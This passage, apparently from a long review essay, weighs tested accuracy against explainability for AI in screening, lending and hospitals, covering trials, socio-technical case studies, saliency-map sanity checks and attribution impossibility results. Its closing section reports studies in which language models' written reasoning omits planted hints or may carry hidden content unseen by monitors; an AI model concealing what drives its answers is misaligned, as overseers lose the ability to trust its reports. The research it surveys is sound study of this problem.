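The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

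| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No (p = 0.88) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 | No test reported |
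| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 | No test reported |

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was not much worse, and set the limit at a 20 per cent higher rate of interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. The data are compatible with effects from a 35 per cent fall in interval cancers to an 18 per cent rise.

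The clear gain was in sensitivity. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80. They also imply about 82 interval cancers (those that appeared after screening) with AI and 93 without, a difference of only about 11. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have surfaced in a later round, and some might never have caused harm, but finding any of them raises sensitivity.

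Even so, this is much better evidence than a heat map could provide. It shows what happened to women when radiologists worked with the software, and nobody had to understand the network to collect it. But the researchers did not compare radiologists who saw explanations with those who did not, so the trial cannot show that explanations are useless.

### Other patients, other hospitals, later versions

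A trial result is an average, so it can hide poor performance on some patients. A system that reads 95 per cent of X-rays correctly could be right for 98 per cent of the nine-tenths of patients who resemble its training data and for only 68 per cent of the rest. Gommers and colleagues checked for some such differences and found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density. But a subgroup check works only for groups that somebody thought to define. Explanations can help by suggesting what to test next, as "portable" would have done.

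The comparison with drugs also weakens once a system is used outside the trial. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a network's accuracy depends on scanners, staff routines and lighting. A paper quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the system could not grade.

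The time a trial takes causes a similar problem. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. A hospital that installs a later version of the software, or replaces its scanners, can no longer apply the result directly.

Blackman and Veerapen respond that explanations do not solve this either, since a wrong answer at the new hospital can also come with a plausible explanation. They are right, and the solution is mostly more testing, with a local trial period before full use and repeated checks afterward. Those checks require someone to find out what the right answers were.

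### When nobody learns the right answer

Doctors can usually find out whether a cancer screening result was right, because a biopsy confirms or rules out a suspected tumour and a missed one often becomes apparent within a few years. Lending decisions are harder to check, because a bank learns which borrowers default but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refused thousands of reliable applicants could still have an excellent record on the loans it approved.

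In other fields, the right answer is disputed. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, notes that clinicians may not agree on a ground truth for some questions. The review raises this as a problem for explanations, but it is at least as serious for tests, which need a correct answer to compare the output with. Buijsman adds that in social settings a system's output often changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

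In a well-known example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records showed fewer deaths among patients with asthma because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. The model's prediction would have counted as accurate in a test on similar records, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have turned away the patients who needed it most.

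London replied that the model had correctly predicted deaths under existing treatment, and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question. This is a fair defence of testing in principle, but in practice somebody has to notice that the model is being used to answer a question it wasn't tested on. Seeing "asthma lowers risk" in a readable model is one way to notice.

### Reasons owed even when the system is right

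Some objections to this view would apply even if testing were perfect. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce medical resources, fair procedure requires explainability as well as accuracy. Buijsman collects related arguments. Vredenburgh argues that people have a claim to explanations because they have an interest in speaking up for themselves, which includes planning around the rules and seeking a remedy for mistakes. Lazar argues that power over people must be exercised legitimately, and that good results alone do not make its exercise legitimate.

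Instead of an explanation, someone who puts tested performance first could give the loan applicant the system's purpose, its error rates, its results for different groups, and a complaints procedure. Buijsman thinks such disclosures give people good grounds to object to a system as a whole. The disclosures do not help much with a single decision, such as a refusal based on a debt that was entered twice.

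Knowing the reasons for a decision may not satisfy the person it affects. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes how a simple algorithm in England assigned exam grades partly by schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Students understood the calculation well enough to see that it was unfair, and they protested in cities across the country.

### The outcome-based reply

In a 2026 article, Stefan Buijsman of Delft University of Technology accepts, for the sake of argument, the performance-first premise that only outcomes matter, but argues that explainability leads to better outcomes in many current uses. In high-stakes settings, a person usually receives the system's output and makes the decision, so the accuracy of that final decision is what counts.

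Hatherley and colleagues made an earlier version of this argument. They argued that a black box's accuracy helps nobody if doctors distrust and ignore it, and suggested that preferring accurate black boxes might also be a lethal prejudice. Buijsman adds experimental evidence of two opposite failures.

The first is ignoring good advice. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When its answer differed from theirs, they kept their own in 72 per cent of cases. They scored 53.9 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without the AI.

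The second is over-reliance. In a 2022 study, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI system was 85 per cent accurate made worse decisions than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they put in less time and effort.

Telling people how accurate a system is does not fix this. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that participants agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent when told it was 60 per cent accurate. These results are a problem for Blackman and Veerapen, who defend black boxes on the condition that a clinician weighs the output against everything else. Stier also warns in *Lost in digitalization* (2026), without evidence, that the habit of trusting the computer may leave the final decision to AI.

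The second half of Buijsman's argument is about what happens after a mistake. An organisation makes better decisions over time if people can challenge errors and engineers can correct their causes. A person can dispute a wrong figure if she sees the data, but to dispute the reasoning she has to know what it was. To fix a fault, engineers need to know why the system failed. The cause is sometimes easy to guess, as when Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, but many causes are subtler. A test score from the day of deployment doesn't measure how well people can challenge errors or engineers can correct their causes.

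Buijsman has shown that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the final outcome, but he has much less evidence that explanations would improve it. He acknowledges that people shown feature attributions or counterfactuals generally do not make better decisions. He argues that these methods fail because they do not produce understanding, and points out that participants were no better at predicting the model's behaviour. He may be right, but a regulator can only require methods that exist. He does cite a few experiments with more encouraging results, in which researchers tailored explanations so that people could easily check the answer.

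He also concedes that the outcome-based argument against an opaque system no longer applies if the system still leads to better results once people use it. The Swedish trial comes close to such a case, because it measured what radiologists and software achieved together. A regulator who puts performance first can therefore answer half of his criticism by requiring tests of the decisions people make with the system, but the other half, about correcting mistakes over the years, is harder to answer.

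Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from the decision that needs explaining. One sepsis system suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctor then makes a diagnosis from test results she understands. A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues lets software approve high-scoring claims and has an employee assess the rest without AI help, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

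The bank could do the same, letting its model approve loans and having officers decide the remaining applications from scratch. This would cost more, and it would work only if the officers were not influenced by knowing that the model had not approved an application. Officers who know that the model approves the easy cases can infer that it did not approve the ones they receive.

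## The view that explanation is the work of a whole organisation

A loan officer could be unable to act on even a perfect explanation of the model's output, because the bank allows three minutes per application or because only a manager can overrule the score. Supporters of the socio-technical view therefore hold that an explanation succeeds only if it reaches someone with the time to consider it, the knowledge to judge it and the authority to act on it. On this view, the bank has to make its whole decision process explainable, including the model.

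Time, knowledge and authority often belong to different people. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, discusses two companies that were working out how to use predictive maintenance, which is software that uses sensor data to warn that a machine may fail. At one of them, a pump manufacturer, it takes two groups to explain why the software flagged an unusual reading. Data analysts work out which pattern in the data caused the flag, and service technicians judge whether the pattern means a fault or something rare but normal.

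At the other company, managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust or postpone warnings because they feared that operators would tamper with the software to save themselves work. Operators worried that the key users would be too far from the machines to judge. Explanations sent to the key users would therefore reach people with too little knowledge, while the operators would have the knowledge but too little authority to act on it. Herrmann adds that managers must set aside time for explanations during ordinary work, and that staff need to know their supervisors will back them when they challenge the software. These findings come from interviews and group discussions about possible arrangements, and Herrmann did not measure whether any of the arrangements reduces errors.

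### Who did what, when and why

*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes a seller at a cloud software company who has to bid for a large contract. An AI tool recommends a price. The seller studies the tool's explanation, finds it sound, submits the bid and loses to a competitor. The explanation may have been accurate but incomplete. The client might have had a tight budget that was missing from the model's data, or a pandemic might have started after the model was trained.

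*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) proposes "social transparency", which means showing, next to the system's output, who did what with similar outputs in the past, when, and why. In its example, a seller named Aziz sees that more than 65 per cent of his colleagues rejected the tool's recommended price, and that a director sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Feature attribution could not have shown him either fact, because neither is in the model.

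A hospital could do the same for the flagged X-ray. The doctor might read that a radiologist with fifteen years' experience dismissed a similar flag on another patient's X-ray last month because it came from a scanner marking, and that that patient's follow-up scan was clear.

The 2021 study explored this idea by interviewing 29 people who use or build AI about an imaginary system. Their answers show what they thought would help them, which is weaker evidence than a test of their decisions. Colleagues' choices can also mislead. If each doctor accepts a flag partly because the previous doctor accepted a similar one, ten acceptances on the screen may reflect only one independent judgement.

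### The gap between a technique and its setting

In 2000 the computer scientist Mark Ackerman gave the name "sociotechnical gap" to the distance between what people need from a system when they work together and what the technology can support. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a procedure for diagnosing why explanations fail. The procedure has six blocks, three technical and three social, which a team can work through in any order and return to as it learns more.

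They applied it for a year and a half at a cybersecurity company they call SecureCorp, whose clients are mainly banks. The company had spent $10 million on Atlas, a system that helps analysts find firewall ports that someone opened and forgot to close. Atlas was reportedly 92 per cent accurate and explained its recommendations, but less than 2 per cent of the workforce used it.

| Block | What the team asks | What the researchers found at SecureCorp |
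|---|---|---|
| Data | Where did the data come from, and what can they show? | Staff had collected them for compliance and kept few records of how they processed them |
| Model | What can the model do, and what can it not do? | An outside vendor owned it, and SecureCorp could not inspect it |
| Explanation | How does the software produce explanations? | A post-hoc method that needed no access to the model explained single recommendations |
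| Trust | Where does trust in the system break down? | Analysts did not know how Atlas worked and expected to take the blame for its errors |
| Actionability | What do users need before they can act on an explanation? | Analysts felt exposed and could not see what colleagues had done |
| Values | Where do the company's priorities and its staff's conflict? | The company made analysts liable when Atlas was wrong |

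After shadowing ten analysts for two weeks, the researchers started with actionability. The analysts all knew the story of Julie, whom the company had fired after she followed a mistaken recommendation to close some ports. A better heat map or list of features would not have protected her colleagues from being fired the same way.

SecureCorp then renegotiated liability with the vendor and rewrote its training so that new analysts would know the terms. It also added a record of past decisions beside each explanation. The analysts chose its contents: the earlier analyst's years of experience but not their name, the decision and whether it removed the threat, the dates of the decision and of the last data update, and a reason in a standard format. None of these changes involved examining the model's inner workings. Within a month 93 per cent of analysts were using Atlas, and use averaged 94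 per cent over the next four months.

This is a remarkable change, but only in how much analysts used Atlas. An analyst who accepted every recommendation would count as fully engaged and, if the accuracy figure is right, would be wrong about 8% of the time. Analysts reported that they now had a better sense of when to trust Atlas. Ehsan and colleagues do not report how often analysts caught its mistakes, although SecureCorp could have counted this from the new record, which includes outcomes. The company also changed several things at once, so the liability terms may have mattered more than the record did.

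An earlier case in the same article makes the causes a little easier to separate. At a large technology company, only 10 per cent of sellers used Kuro, a pricing tool that displayed its top three features and its confidence. Before changing the software, the researchers asked sellers to note in a shared spreadsheet what they had done with borderline recommendations and why. Use rose to 42 per cent, even though sellers had to leave their normal workflow to read the spreadsheet, and later to 87 per cent after engineers built the record into the tool. Neither case had a comparison group. The users and developers worked for the same organisation, and nobody in the position of the loan applicant took part.

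### Explaining around a language model

Ehsan and Riedl extend the argument to large language models. In 2023 one of them asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their papers. The summary contained made-up author names and publication details, and it added a cultural dimension to a framework that had only social and technical ones. Ehsan, the framework's lead author, nearly missed the mistake. They argue that opening the model would not have helped, since the popular services keep the weights private and most users could not make sense of them anyway.

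Ehsan and Riedl propose looking for explanations outside the model. One source is a record of what colleagues did with its outputs, which requires no access to the weights. Software can also break a question into smaller ones that are easier to check. For example, if a model summarises a patient's file, a program could ask it separately which drug the patient takes, at what dose and since when, and a nurse could compare the answers with the file. Ehsan and Riedl report that challenging a model in this way has helped users judge whether to trust its answer.

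Their remaining proposal concerns "seams", their term for mismatches between the conditions developers assumed and the conditions of actual use, such as when a system trained on North American data is deployed in South Asia. A design team imagines a failure, asks what the team would have to do to cause it, and so finds the mismatches that could produce it. The team then decides which mismatches to reveal to users and which to conceal. Concealment may keep a screen readable, but a developer could also use it to hide an embarrassing weakness, so an auditor ought to see the full list.

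*Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the record of who did what, when and why to include which human roles or qualities people attribute to the model, and which of those attributions are justified. If a patient treats a hospital chatbot as a nurse, for example, explaining the model's weights would not correct the misunderstanding.

These methods help people decide when to rely on a language model, but they reveal much less about why it produced a particular output. Someone who puts tested performance first could adopt the small questions as one more test. A claimant refused benefits by an office that used a language model would still need to know which facts and rules led to the refusal.

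### Designing for who, what and how

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* offers a three-step design procedure in which the team decides who needs the explanation, then what to explain, and then how to deliver it. In the first step, the team sorts people by their goals and by what they know about the field and the technology. In the second, it chooses whether to explain one output or the whole model, and whether to describe how inputs affect outputs or how the model works internally. It also considers how much access to the model and how much computing power it has available. In the third, it chooses among numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

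Each choice can favour some people over others. Developers usually see the model in detail, while patients and applicants get a simplified story. The article links this to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers, such as excluding them from producing and sharing knowledge that affects them. It also warns that organisations can use explanations for legitimation, telling people enough to make them comply with a decision but not enough to let them challenge it.

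One of its examples is a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A chart could correctly show that previous admissions raised a patient's risk score. If poorer patients have more admissions because they get worse care, the chart makes that disadvantage look like a neutral medical fact.

Under the procedure, patients and customers would get text or counterfactuals that take little mental effort to understand, and the internal workings would be reserved for developers. But according to the article, explanations in fluent text may sacrifice faithfulness and create a false sense of understanding. Unless the organisation checks the text with particular care, the people with the most at stake could get the least reliable explanations.

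### The argument in steps

The case for the socio-technical view comes to this:

1. Explanations in critical domains are there to help someone make a good decision, correct a bad one or answer for it. (A claim about purpose.)
2. An explanation does this only if someone with enough time, knowledge and authority acts on it. (Empirical.)
3. Whether such a person exists depends largely on workload, training, liability and the rules for overriding the system. (Empirical.)
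4. Some facts that people need in order to judge an output are not in the model. (Empirical.)
5. An organisation can therefore satisfy a requirement about the model alone and still defeat its purpose.
6. So the requirement should cover the whole decision process. (A recommendation.)

The fourth premise is the easiest to accept, since no model can take account of a budget cut that happened after its training and does not appear in its inputs. Kuro supports the third, because overriding its price triggered audits and escalations, which sellers avoided by ignoring the tool. "Largely" is a guess, because neither case included a measure of how much a better technical explanation would have achieved on its own. The first premise leaves out the view that people are owed reasons even when nothing will change as a result, though someone who holds that view could add it to the list.

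Step 5 follows from the premises, but step 6 needs more support. A regulator could agree that staffing and liability matter but still cover them in separate rules and use "explainability" for something narrower.

### Whether anyone can check it

That alternative is attractive because the wide definition is hard to enforce. If explainability includes contracts, training and office culture, an inspector may not know what would count as a failure. *In Terms of Explainability* treats explaining as a social process in which people exchange information until the person's need is met, and counts anything that contributes to understanding as an explanation. That may well be how people explain things to each other, but it means that an informal conversation between colleagues could count as an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues call their framework "generative, not normative", so it helps a team find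 problems but doesn't set a standard the team could fail.

Responsibility is also spread across the organisation. Staff who tried the framework at SecureCorp complained that nobody knew who owned each block. They suggested giving each block to the group with the most to lose if it went wrong. At SecureCorp that would often have meant the analysts, who had already seen a colleague lose her job over an error in software they could not inspect. It would be better to give each block to someone with the power to change it.

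A rule can meet this objection by requiring particular facts about the process. An inspector can find out how many minutes a doctor has per flag, whether she can override it without a manager's consent, and what happened to the last ten people who did. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023), which applies Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication to AI, offers a usable standard for success. The recipient needs enough confidence to accept or reject the information in the situation at hand, but not perfect understanding. Confidence can be misplaced, so a hospital should test the decisions as well. It could add some wrong outputs to a set of old cases, give doctors the usual amount of time, and count how many of the wrong outputs they reject. These checks make much of what the socio-technical view requires about as easy to verify as a claim about accuracy. Culture is still hard to inspect,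 so a rule should probably leave it out.

### Paperwork in place of understanding

An organisation can document a good process without following one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a person who only presses an approval button is not supervising a system. It also describes how responsibility disappears when several parties share it: the provider blames the conditions of use, the organisation blames the complexity of the technology, and the user claims to have followed the recommendation. All three might have complete records and still deflect responsibility in this way.

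More documentation can make this worse. Participants in the Kuro project resisted new questionnaires, and the team used only part of a 36-item fact sheet because, as one developer put it, the full version was "too much trouble for too little value". The record of past decisions could also lose its value, because a doctor with forty flags to clear will soon start entering "agree with AI" as the reason.

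*Beyond Technocratic XAI* calls the result "performative transparency". It recommends stating each method's assumptions and limits, evaluating the methods, letting clinicians report confusing explanations, and logging when staff consult explanations and how they use them. An organisation could also do all of this for show, but in a working process, reports lead to changes. Herrmann suggests that if staff keep making the same correction to the software's output, the organisation should consider reconfiguring the software. An inspector could search the log for such corrections and ask what the organisation did about them. The inspector should also look more closely at a log in which nobody ever disagrees with the system, and at how the organisation treats staff who do disagree. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* insists that organisations must not penalise them.

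This answers the objection in principle. Whether organisations behave this way without an inspector at the door is a matter for field studies.

### An explanation that misstates the model

A hospital can give its doctors time, training and the authority to override the AI, and still show them a heat map that highlights a part of the lung the network did not use. Its good procedures then help to spread a false explanation. When staff at the pump manufacturer think they understand why the AI flagged a reading, they write a new rule into a second, more readable program. If they have misunderstood the reason, their mistake becomes a rule, though at least one that colleagues can read and test.

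The heart-failure example in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* shows how easily an error can enter an explanation. Its chart for the doctor lists three main reasons for a high score: a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15). The sentence it suggests adding to the chart gives the first two reasons but replaces high blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions". A doctor who read only the sentence would get a different account from one who read the chart, and neither would know whether the chart matched the model.

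Supporters can reply that a good process catches some of these errors. A colleague may notice that the chart and the sentence disagree, and the record of past decisions does not depend on the explanation method. But checking outcomes will not expose a false explanation attached to a correct output. If the patient does have pneumonia, the flag was right, and the staff will go on trusting the map. Keenan and Sokol, who want explanation to become a dialogue, accept that post-hoc methods often cannot guarantee correct explanations. Dialogue would not fix this, because a doctor who asked further questions would get answers from the same unfaithful method.

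The most defensible form of the socio-technical view therefore keeps technical explanations as one component of the system and tests them separately. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* comes close to this position, since it asks for technical faithfulness in explanations for developers and for evaluation of every method in use. The rule should also require each component to pass on its own. Excellent staffing should not make up for a false heat map, and a hospital whose doctors have no time to look at the map should fail even if the map is faithful. If the map fails its test, the hospital should take it off the screen, but it can keep the record of what earlier doctors did with similar flags and what happened to their patients.

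## Do technical explanations describe what the model did?

A hospital that wants to remove false heat maps from its screens has to identify them first, and its radiologists cannot do that by looking. If a map highlights the part of the lung where a radiologist sees pneumonia, it will look right to her whether or not the network used that part. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness do not necessarily go together. The hospital also has no correct maps to compare against, because making them would require knowing how the network reached its output, which is what the heat maps were meant to explain.

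### Ways to test faithfulness

In a deletion test, software greys out patches of the X-ray one at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the pneumonia score after each one. If the map is faithful, the score should fall much faster than when the software greys out patches at random. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked patches first. If the map is faithful, the score should climb quickly.

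The network never saw X-rays with grey holes during training, so the score may fall just because the image looks strange. Hooker and colleagues' test, Remove and Retrain, avoids this problem by training a new network on images that lack the highest-ranked parts. If the new network does about as well as the old one, those parts mattered less than their ranking suggested. But the new network is not the one the hospital uses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the model, so they cannot retrain it.

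Developers can also test an explanation method on a network they have trained to rely on a known feature. They might add a small mark to every pneumonia X-ray in a training set and to no others, train a network on the images, and confirm that its score drops sharply when they erase the mark. They then know that the network relies on the mark, so a map that highlights the lungs and ignores the mark is wrong. This is the most convincing of these tests, but passing it shows only that the method finds planted faults, and real ones may be subtler.

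### Maps that ignore the network

Several popular methods failed a test that takes less work to run. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as the weights are replaced. Plain saliency maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map from the fully randomized network as from the trained one. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did too.

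Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the picture. They then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained model. The two looked strikingly alike, so people had mistaken a drawing of the bird for an explanation of why the network recognised it.

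Integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave results that were harder to interpret. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, its maps still showed the outline of the bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

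*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods which failed these checks had done very well on other measures of quality, so a requirement should not rest on a single test. Passing these checks also proves little on its own. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a newer kind of image network, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the check shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still point to the wrong part of the image.

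### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which have only seven inputs, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs placed the same word at the same rank less than a tenth of the time. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but integrated gradients and another slope-based method showed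 almost no correlation across single pixels (0.001).

These explanations can disagree without any of them being false, because they can answer different questions. A slope measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares the applicant with somebody else. In practice, users do not know which question they need answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

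*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods built to satisfy the same standard conditions tend to produce similar attributions. Two methods may therefore agree because of their shared conditions, and their agreement may reveal nothing about the model. This is a reason against requiring two methods and accepting the explanation when they agree.

### The same applicant, a different reference customer

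Even one method can give conflicting answers. The earlier Shapley example showed that the choice of reference customer can change how much of the decision is attributed to income and to debt. It can also turn a negative share into a positive one. For example, the bank could use the same model but compare the applicant with customer B instead of customer A, the reference customer in the earlier example.

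| Income | Debt | Score, compared with A | Score, compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference customer's | Reference customer's | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Applicant's | Reference customer's | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reference customer's | Applicant's | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The gap to explain is now 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Averaging over the two orders, as before, gives

Income: (−0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.15

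Debt: (0.00 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.05

Her debts receive −0.125 when she is compared with customer A and +0.05 when she is compared with customer B, so in the second comparison they appear to have helped her. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and the arithmetic is correct each time.

The +0.05 could badly mislead the applicant. She might conclude that she has no reason to pay off her debts, but with customer A's debts and her own income she would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.20. Customer B also scores below 0.43, the lowest score at which this bank lends. The second calculation therefore doesn't answer the applicant's question, because it explains why she did worse than somebody else the bank would have refused.

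Larger reference groups have the same problem. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two population groups. It explains one person's result twice, once using that person's own group as the reference and once using everybody. Changing the reference group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

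A requirement for Shapley values therefore has to fix the reference before the bank sees the application. For a refused applicant, a sensible choice would be people whom the bank approved by a small margin, since she wants to know what separated her from them. The bank should record this group and use it for everyone who applies for that kind of loan. Even then, the applicant would need a counterfactual to learn what to change.

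### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The applicant's debts got a positive share although lighter debts could have doubled her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the reference cases.
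- **Linearity:** if the model merely adds up separate functions of the inputs, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that some reference cases lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, and that the model's family is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way farther away. Neural networks of any reasonable size are that flexible.

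Suppose an analyst looks only at the attribution for income and has to say whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Let specificity be her chance of correctly answering "raise", taking the worst case among models where it does, and let sensitivity be the same for "lower". The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each. To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model with any given attribution and any given behaviour near the applicant, by adjusting its output only for people unlike her. A model in which higher income helps her and one in which it hurts her can therefore produce identical attributions for her.

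This worst-case result means that an attribution alone cannot guarantee the right answer, but it doesn't establish how often attributions are wrong for real models. For linear models, most attribution methods give correct answers. The researchers therefore also measured average performance. In a very simple family of one-input models, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain slopes and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried was about as accurate as random guessing.

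They did find that plain slopes perfectly detect whether a sufficiently small change in an input affects the output. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times with different input values. This is less elegant than a Shapley value, but it measures the effect directly.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, meaning that every input gets its own place with no ties. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The result applies when two correlated inputs can rank in opposite orders in equally good models. If one model relies more on income and another more on the ratio of debt to income, any single ranking is wrong about one of them.

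In the paper's credit example, a lender retrains the same kind of model on the same data 20 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. SHAP can rank income as the main factor in about half of the versions and the debt ratio in the rest. So the main reason given in a refusal letter could change after a routine retraining, even if nothing about the applicant had. The paper reports such instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

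Caraker and colleagues also found that averaging the Shapley values of at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1 per cent, although interchangeable inputs are then reported as tied. Averaging is a good way to study what predicts default in general. It is much less useful to the applicant, because the bank used only one model to refuse her and the average mostly describes the others. For her, the bank should keep the exact version that produced the score. An auditor assessing the bank's method as a whole should ask for the average, or at least for evidence that the ranking holds after retraining.

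### When the explainer has an interest in the result

So far the bank has been honest but possibly careless. Bordt and colleagues ask what happens when the person or company giving the explanation would prefer that nobody challenge the decision. They call such settings adversarial, and their main example is a refused loan. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer debugging a model, everyone wants the explanation to be right.

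They argue that an explanation helps an applicant challenge a refusal only if it is true. A complicated model's decision usually has no single true reason, and many methods and settings give defensible but different explanations. The bank chooses among them and has no incentive to choose one that exposes a problem. An outside examiner may be able to show that an explanation is inconsistent with the model, but not that another is more correct. They also argue that an examiner who can run the model to check the explanation could test the model for discrimination directly.

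An organisation can have many explanations to choose from for a single decision. Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual in a standard German credit dataset. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. An organisation can therefore shape an explanation without stating anything false, and may do so unintentionally by choosing the version that looks most reasonable.

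This makes a post-hoc explanation from an interested party weak evidence that a decision was sound. Leonelli similarly objects that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. He is right about LIME. Exact Shapley values are computed from the model's real outputs, so the problem with them is mostly that someone other than the challenger chose the comparison.

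Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useless once an examiner can run the model. But an examiner still has to decide what to test, and explanations have helped with that, as with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. The examiner should generate the explanations herself, though. A rule that fixed the method, its settings and the reference in advance would also remove much of the bank's discretion, but the bank would still choose the model.

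In a hospital, the doctor and the software company both want a correct diagnosis, but their interests may diverge after a missed tumour. An explanation that the hospital stored when the doctor saw the X-ray is better evidence than one the company produces after a complaint.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text is also an output of the model, which is easy to forget because it reads like a person's careful explanation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

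| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer that the model had already reached | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs the written steps to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove steps, and see whether performance suffers as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden content | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

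Most measurements of whether a chain of thought is faithful come from experiments with planted hints. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the answer switches to C, the hint caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

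Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Hints about the user's opinion were acknowledged 53.9 per cent of the time. Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A claimant who receives only the final answer from a benefits office would therefore usually get the text less likely to disclose what influenced it.

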